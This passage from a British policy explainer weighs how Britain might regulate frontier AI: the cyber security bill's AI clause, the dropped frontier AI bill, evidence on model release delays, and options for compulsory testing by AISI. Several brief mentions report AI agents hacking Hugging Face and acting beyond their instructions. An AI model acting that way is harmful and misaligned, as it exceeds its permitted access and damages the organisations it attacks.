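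The bill was not yet law in early December. The website Ayes and Noes records a Commons vote on 24 November on whether to reject Lords amendment 108. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. The two Houses must agree on a final text before the bill can receive Royal Assent.

The consultation on the regulations may be the best chance to influence the clause. Water companies could explain which records they can realistically keep, AI developers could describe what a near miss looks like in practice, and campaign groups could argue for wider duties. A consultation would be better than no scrutiny, but it is a poor substitute for a debate in Parliament, because ministers choose the questions and do not have to follow the answers.

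### Why did ministers change their minds?

The obvious explanation is that AI agents had started to attack real organisations, first when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and then in AISI's own tests. In the US, Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, reported that two members of Congress had responded to the Hugging Face breach with a bill to create security standards. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes another proposal whose sponsors cited the hack, which would let the US Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

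The evidence for Britain is less direct. Narayan's written statement of 12 October refers to agents that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions", which fits both incidents, but it names neither. Both incidents happened in July, and ministers must have known about at least one of them when they rejected the peers' amendments in September. The incidents probably made ministers more worried about agents, but they can't by themselves explain why the government then proposed a clause in October.

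Warnings from inside the companies came closer to the decision. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over safety in September. On 12 October Narayan told the companies to "listen when your scientists warn of serious dangers" and not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks. He therefore knew of the warnings, but this doesn't show that they led to the amendment, which deals with essential services and incidents and does not protect employees who speak out.

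Parliament was pressing ministers too. Chi Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the Hugging Face incident on 4 September, and a week later more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham for a ban on superintelligence. Peers had shown that the cyber bill could carry AI amendments, and they could have pushed their own versions to a vote in October. The government has no majority in the Lords, so it risked losing to a stronger proposal if it didn't offer one of its own. Kidron had already beaten it five times over copyright. No minister appears to have given this risk as a reason for adding the powers.

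A more ordinary explanation is that ministers often reject an amendment in committee and come back at the next stage with a version drafted by their own lawyers. Narayan's statement to the Commons on 7 September came only days after the rejection, so officials may already have been working on the subject. If so, ministers objected to the peers' version, especially to giving AISI a veto over new products, but did not change their minds about whether to prepare for dangerous agents.

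The clause itself fits this explanation best. The government addressed what happens once an agent is in use, such as reporting, investigation and learning from mistakes. It left out the two things the peers most wanted, the shutdown power and the requirement for AISI's approval.

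## Why is there no law on frontier AI, and would compulsory testing cost Britain access to models?

The peers who wanted AISI to approve AI products were asking for a stronger version of Labour's own earlier plan. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models. Ministers then planned a bill requiring those companies to submit models for testing, but never introduced it. In December 2026 the business secretary argued that such a law could cut Britain off from the best AI.

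### What happened to the bill Labour promised?

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release, although the companies had voluntarily agreed to this at the Bletchley summit. MPs pointed this out a few weeks before Labour made its promise, and the Commons science and technology committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused.

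Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation", but in the King's Speech in July 2024 the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", and it did not list an AI bill. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill in 2025 would turn AI companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties and make AISI independent of ministers.

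The plan then changed several times:

- **February 2025:** The Guardian reported that ministers had put off a short bill they had hoped to publish before Christmas. It would have required companies to hand over their large models for AISI to test.
- **June 2025:** The Guardian reported that ministers now wanted a "comprehensive" bill, covering copyright as well as safety, and that it would take at least another year.
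- **December 2025:** Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, in effect ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future.
- **May 2026:** The King's Speech did not include an AI bill.

Broadening the bill probably did more damage than the first delay. The short version needed a definition of a powerful model and a procedure for testing it, and would have affected perhaps half a dozen companies. The longer version also needed a settlement between technology firms and the creative industries, which ministers still had not found in March 2026, so safety testing had to wait on a dispute that had very little to do with it.

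### Why did ministers drop it?

Ministers have publicly given some of the reasons there is no law on frontier AI. They say that existing regulators can deal with most AI where people use it, and that expertise matters more than new statutes. In his October 2026 speech, Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution, when Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills but the state could not enforce them. Things began to improve in 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors.

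The factory inspectorate is a good example, but it supports the case for a law at least as well as the case for AISI. The inspectors got their job from an Act of Parliament, which also gave them the right to enter a mill without the owner's permission. AISI has no right of entry, though it has many more experts than the inspectorate had.

Narayan also argued that developers increasingly distribute capable models openly, so no country can be "an isolated island". This limits what any British law can achieve, though it applies more to models that anyone can download than to those that OpenAI or Anthropic sell as a service.

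The best-known explanation, American pressure, rests on press reports. In February 2025, unnamed Labour figures told the Guardian that ministers wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That month, at a summit in Paris, Vice-President JD Vance warned other governments against excessive regulation, and Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's declaration. But no published document appears to show American officials asking Britain to drop the bill.

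Ministers have likewise not given economic growth as the reason the bill disappeared, though they have said many times that they want AI to increase it. Others have given that reason, including one speaker in a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), who argued that the UK "fears impeding growth and points to Europe" as a warning. The same speaker said the government was bringing in a cyber security law covering many sectors but had hesitated over a comparable approach to AI safety.

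Neither explanation is strictly needed to account for the lack of a law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, traces the preference for waiting to the years after the 2016 Brexit vote, when the government wanted an "agile" approach with no rules specific to AI. In 2018 a Lords committee thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Governments of both parties have since given reasons for waiting.

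American pressure may well explain why the bill was delayed in early 2025, but it explains less about 2026. By May of that year the White House had become more interested in testing, so a British testing bill would have looked much less like defiance. It was considering compulsory evaluation of frontier models before release, according to the newsletter AI Central. Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to President Trump, compared the idea to the way the United States approves new drugs.

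### What was the dispute of December 2026 about?

The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave the government's case to the BBC on Sunday 6 December. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to go away (quoted in Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He also thought the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China limited what Britain could achieve alone (Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*).

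Reynolds's main worry was that Britain could lose "access to the frontier models" by taking a legal step. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported that he thought a legal duty to have models independently tested before release would be counter-productive. He added that having rules and nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

A few days earlier Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Her position is compatible with Reynolds's, although the press contrasted the two. Reynolds objected to making testing a legal duty, not to the tests themselves. The norm Metreweli called for could be voluntary, and Constantin does not report her asking for legislation.

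Liam Byrne disagrees with Reynolds more directly, arguing that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Like Reynolds, his Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee accepts that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Byrne's argument works if those firms would rather comply than give up British customers, but Reynolds is not confident that they would. Chi Onwurah had also called for urgent regulation two days before the interview, because of AI's threat to encryption.

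Andy Burnham has put more emphasis on international agreement than on a British law. He told the Liaison Committee on 30 November that nations must urgently agree that humans always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office. He also read MPs part of a letter from AISI. AISI warned in the letter that companies are using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development", according to the transcript published by Byrne. AISI said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

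Ministers have not ruled out all legislation. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the Cabinet Office said it would work out new protections against AI incidents with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. So far this has produced the clause in the cyber security bill, and ministers must consult the industry before making regulations under it. They do not appear to have opened a separate public consultation on AI resilience powers by 7 December.

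### How often do companies hold models back from Britain?

Reynolds's argument is partly a prediction about companies, so their past behaviour is relevant. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It compares when each model reached the US, the EU and the UK, and uses public sources to identify the most likely reason for any delay.

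| Compared with the US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the model then ranked most capable | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |

British users got more than nine in ten of these models at the same time as Americans, including every model that led the ranking GovAI used. The EU's one delay to a leading model, Claude 3 Opus, was only partial, because software developers there could use it immediately.

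The researchers counted 68 delays and non-releases. This total seems to count a model twice if a company held it back from both places, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Another nine had more ordinary causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially the rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have had more trouble than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but they warned that this could change once the EU began to enforce the Act (Figueiredo, 2026).

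Britain and the EU have very similar data protection laws. GovAI's researchers think the gap between them exists because European regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. In 2024, for example, Meta paused training AI on British Facebook posts for only about three months. If the researchers are right, how officials run a testing scheme could matter as much as whether Parliament makes it compulsory.

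Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either place. Markeviciute (2026) wrote in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that the research showed EU rules were stalling AI adoption, but the data cover when companies released models, not how many people used them.

### What can't the study show about a testing duty?

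The study can't show how companies would react to compulsory testing by the government, because neither Britain nor the EU required it during those eight years. A company that accepts data protection law might still refuse to give a government its unreleased models. Or it might find a four-day test much easier to accept than years of uncertainty about personal data.

The evidence on causes is also indirect, because it comes mostly from public statements by companies and journalists. Companies may blame a regulator when their product isn't ready, or say nothing when they are worried about a regulator. The sample leaves out xAI, Microsoft and the Chinese developers, some of which might behave differently.

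People in this dispute often confuse two kinds of access. Reynolds spoke of Britain losing access to frontier models, which suggests access for businesses and the public. Officials reportedly have a narrower fear, that AISI would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator. GovAI studied access for businesses and the public. It has no data on AISI's access, because companies don't publish lists of the models they have shown to AISI.

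A company could end either kind of access without ending the other. OpenAI, for example, could stop sending AISI its unreleased models and still sell ChatGPT in Britain. That seems a more likely response to an unwelcome law than leaving the country, because OpenAI would keep its British customers. A testing duty would forbid this, so the company would have to comply or leave the British market. Creating a regulator without such a duty could be worse for AISI than doing nothing, since companies would have a new reason to be cautious with the government but no obligation to share anything.

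### Could the US government cut off access?

American policy may now threaten Britain's access to models more than anything Parliament does. In 2026 companies began to release some models, including Claude Mythos and a cyber security version of GPT-5.5, only to selected organisations. GovAI's researchers say that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both its widely available model Fable and the restricted version of Mythos. They conclude that US national security concerns may restrict European access more than regulation does.

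Britain could therefore lose access even without a law, but a badly designed law could make American restrictions more likely. If Parliament required companies to give the British government models with the safeguards off, US officials might well object to a foreign government having them, even a close ally. Such a duty would be safer if the two governments agreed on it first. They could build on the joint testing that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, already do. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AI Central.

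Reynolds can worry about a ban on British customers without thinking it likely. Byrne's committee cites OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Losing the best models permanently would put some of that at risk, but a delay of a few weeks would do far less damage, and most businesses would hardly notice because they don't change models on the day a new one appears. The past delays GovAI found are closer to a short wait than a permanent loss, so it would help if ministers said which they have in mind.

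### Did companies leave places that passed binding rules?

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that apply to frontier AI companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that American state bills and international approaches were broadly converging, but that governments still disagreed about definitions and scope.

| Place | Main duties on frontier developers | How companies responded |
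|---|---|---|
| EU | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents; publish a summary of training data | Most large developers signed a code of practice on how to comply; Meta refused |
| California, from January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents; protect whistleblowers | Anthropic endorsed the bill; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with EU or federal arrangements instead |
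| New York, from January 2027 | Similar to California's, with faster reporting of incidents | OpenAI and Anthropic gave the final version some support; a political fund backed by OpenAI's president campaigned against its sponsor |

The companies lobbied hard, got some of the EU's rules softened and then mostly stayed. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all signed the EU code, according to the Brussels think tank CFG. Compliance has been patchier than the signatures suggest. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the Dublin research group AIAL reported that it had assessed 39 summaries of training data by the day enforcement began in August 2026, and found 20 others missing. Some of the published summaries were vague. Google used one document for a whole family of models, even where they differed significantly, while Anthropic and Mistral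 published separate ones.

This is useful evidence that not every binding rule drives companies away, but Britain should be careful about relying on it. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain fewer than 70 million, so a company gives up much less by withholding a model from Britain. Many of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California and would find it very hard to leave. None of the three laws requires a government laboratory to test each model before release. The EU can evaluate models, but a company doesn't need its approval to launch one.

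### Keep testing voluntary

The best argument for the present system is that it works most of the time. AISI gets to test important models before their public release, sometimes with their safeguards off, and it has improved a great deal since MPs complained in May 2024. It can also change its methods as the technology changes. A statute written in 2024 might have focused on chatbots and barely covered agents that break into other companies' computers.

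Voluntary testing also makes it easier for companies to be frank, because engineers who want help with a problem usually tell a tester more than lawyers trying to avoid a fine do.

The system's weakness is its reliance on companies' goodwill, which is least likely when it is most needed. A company that is confident in its safeguards has little to lose by giving AISI access, but one that is behind its competitors, short of money and unsure about its new model has good reasons to refuse. Companies currently decide which risks society should accept, but the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government must make those decisions and be accountable to Parliament for them.

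If ministers want to keep testing voluntary, they could at least publish which companies provided their models and when. MPs asked for something close to this in 2024. Publishing this would not need a new law and would let people outside government judge whether the voluntary system was failing.

### Put AISI on a statutory footing

Parliament could pass an Act making AISI a permanent body with its own duties, a published budget and protection from interference by ministers. Kyle promised a version of this in 2024. The risk of such interference has grown since, because the government now buys AI from some of the companies that AISI tests. A director with legal independence could publish awkward findings about those companies more freely.

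An independent AISI with no power to punish anyone should also be one of the options that worry companies least, because it would ask them for the same things it does now. The reported fear of losing American models is about creating a new regulator, which this would not do.

On the other hand, an Act like this would not give AISI access to any more models. It might also reduce AISI's influence, since AISI is now close to the Prime Minister and can warn him quickly, as it did in its November letter. Independent bodies' reports can go unread in Downing Street, even when they are excellent. The committee also warned that AISI's access to talent needs protecting. That access depends more on salaries and interesting work than on legal status.

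A stronger version would add a right to demand models and information, similar to the powers accident investigators have. That would effectively be compulsory testing, so it would raise the same concern that Britain could lose access to models.

### Make testing a legal duty

"Compulsory testing" can mean two different laws. Under the first, a developer must give AISI a model before release, but can launch it whatever AISI finds. Under the second, the developer needs permission to launch. Labour's short bill, as The Guardian described it, sounds like the first, while the peers' amendment to the cyber bill was the second.

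The case for compulsory testing is quite strong. It would treat all the leading companies alike, so a careful developer would not lose time to a rival that skipped the test. It would end the annual uncertainty over whether AISI will see the next model. It would also add little cost for companies that already cooperate, since they do most of what the law would require.

Several choices would reduce the risk to access. Parliament could:

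- give AISI a short deadline, after which the company may launch even if the tests aren't finished
- accept tests by CAISI in place of its own, so that a company need not go through the process twice
- cover only the few most capable models, to avoid swamping AISI
- let ministers bring the duty into force later, once the US or the EU had something similar

The last of these would partly answer Reynolds's complaint about acting alone, though no minister appears to have proposed it for AI testing.

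Requiring permission to launch a model would be a much stronger power and much harder to get right. AISI would have to decide how much danger is acceptable, and Parliament has given it no standard to apply. The first gap the committee identifies is the lack of an agreed definition of acceptable harm, and Rough notes that experts still disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. Tests can also miss dangers, and a company whose model had passed might use the result in court to argue that it had done enough to prevent an accident.

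Even the strictest test before release could come too late, because if AI is helping to build the next generation of models inside the companies, some of the most serious risks could arise months before anyone prepares a launch. The committee therefore lists weak controls on internal use as a separate gap. Britain would struggle to fill this gap by law, because most of that work happens in the United States. Open-weight models are another difficulty. A Chinese developer with no British customers could put one online without telling AISI, and Parliament could do very little about it.

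The committee doesn't think testing would be enough either. It wants five approaches used together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. This would address the problem more completely than a testing bill, but it would take much longer to pass. The last attempt at a comprehensive bill never reached Parliament.

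### Pursue international rules through the G20

Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has made AI a central subject. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) expects that year to be hugely important for AI regulation and says Burnham wants Britain to lead. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries whose AI companies matter most.

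An international rule would deal with the access argument better than anything Britain could do alone. If every large market required testing, no company could avoid it by leaving one of them. The rule could also cover what happens inside American and Chinese laboratories, which British law mostly can't reach. Britain has something to offer in return, because AISI has spent three years developing ways to test models, and the Cabinet Office wants British organisations to help check companies' claims about how they developed their systems.

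But the G20 works by consensus, and its declarations are not legally binding. It has no permanent secretariat to continue the work when Britain's year ends. Even willing countries can take years to agree a treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which Britain signed in September 2024, took about two years to negotiate. It did not include China, and it lets governments exempt national security.

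The Chinese and American governments also see AI as part of their rivalry, as Reynolds pointed out. Each might welcome limits on the other's models but refuse to let foreigners inspect its own. A realistic result for 2027 would be an agreed way to report serious incidents, or a shared statement that the most capable models should have independent tests before release. Either would be close to what the head of MI6 asked for and could make a later British law much easier to defend.

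Byrne's committee is more ambitious. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security during its presidency, but it does not want ministers to wait for one before acting at home. If they do wait, other governments may reasonably ask why Britain wants them to accept rules it has been unwilling to pass itself.
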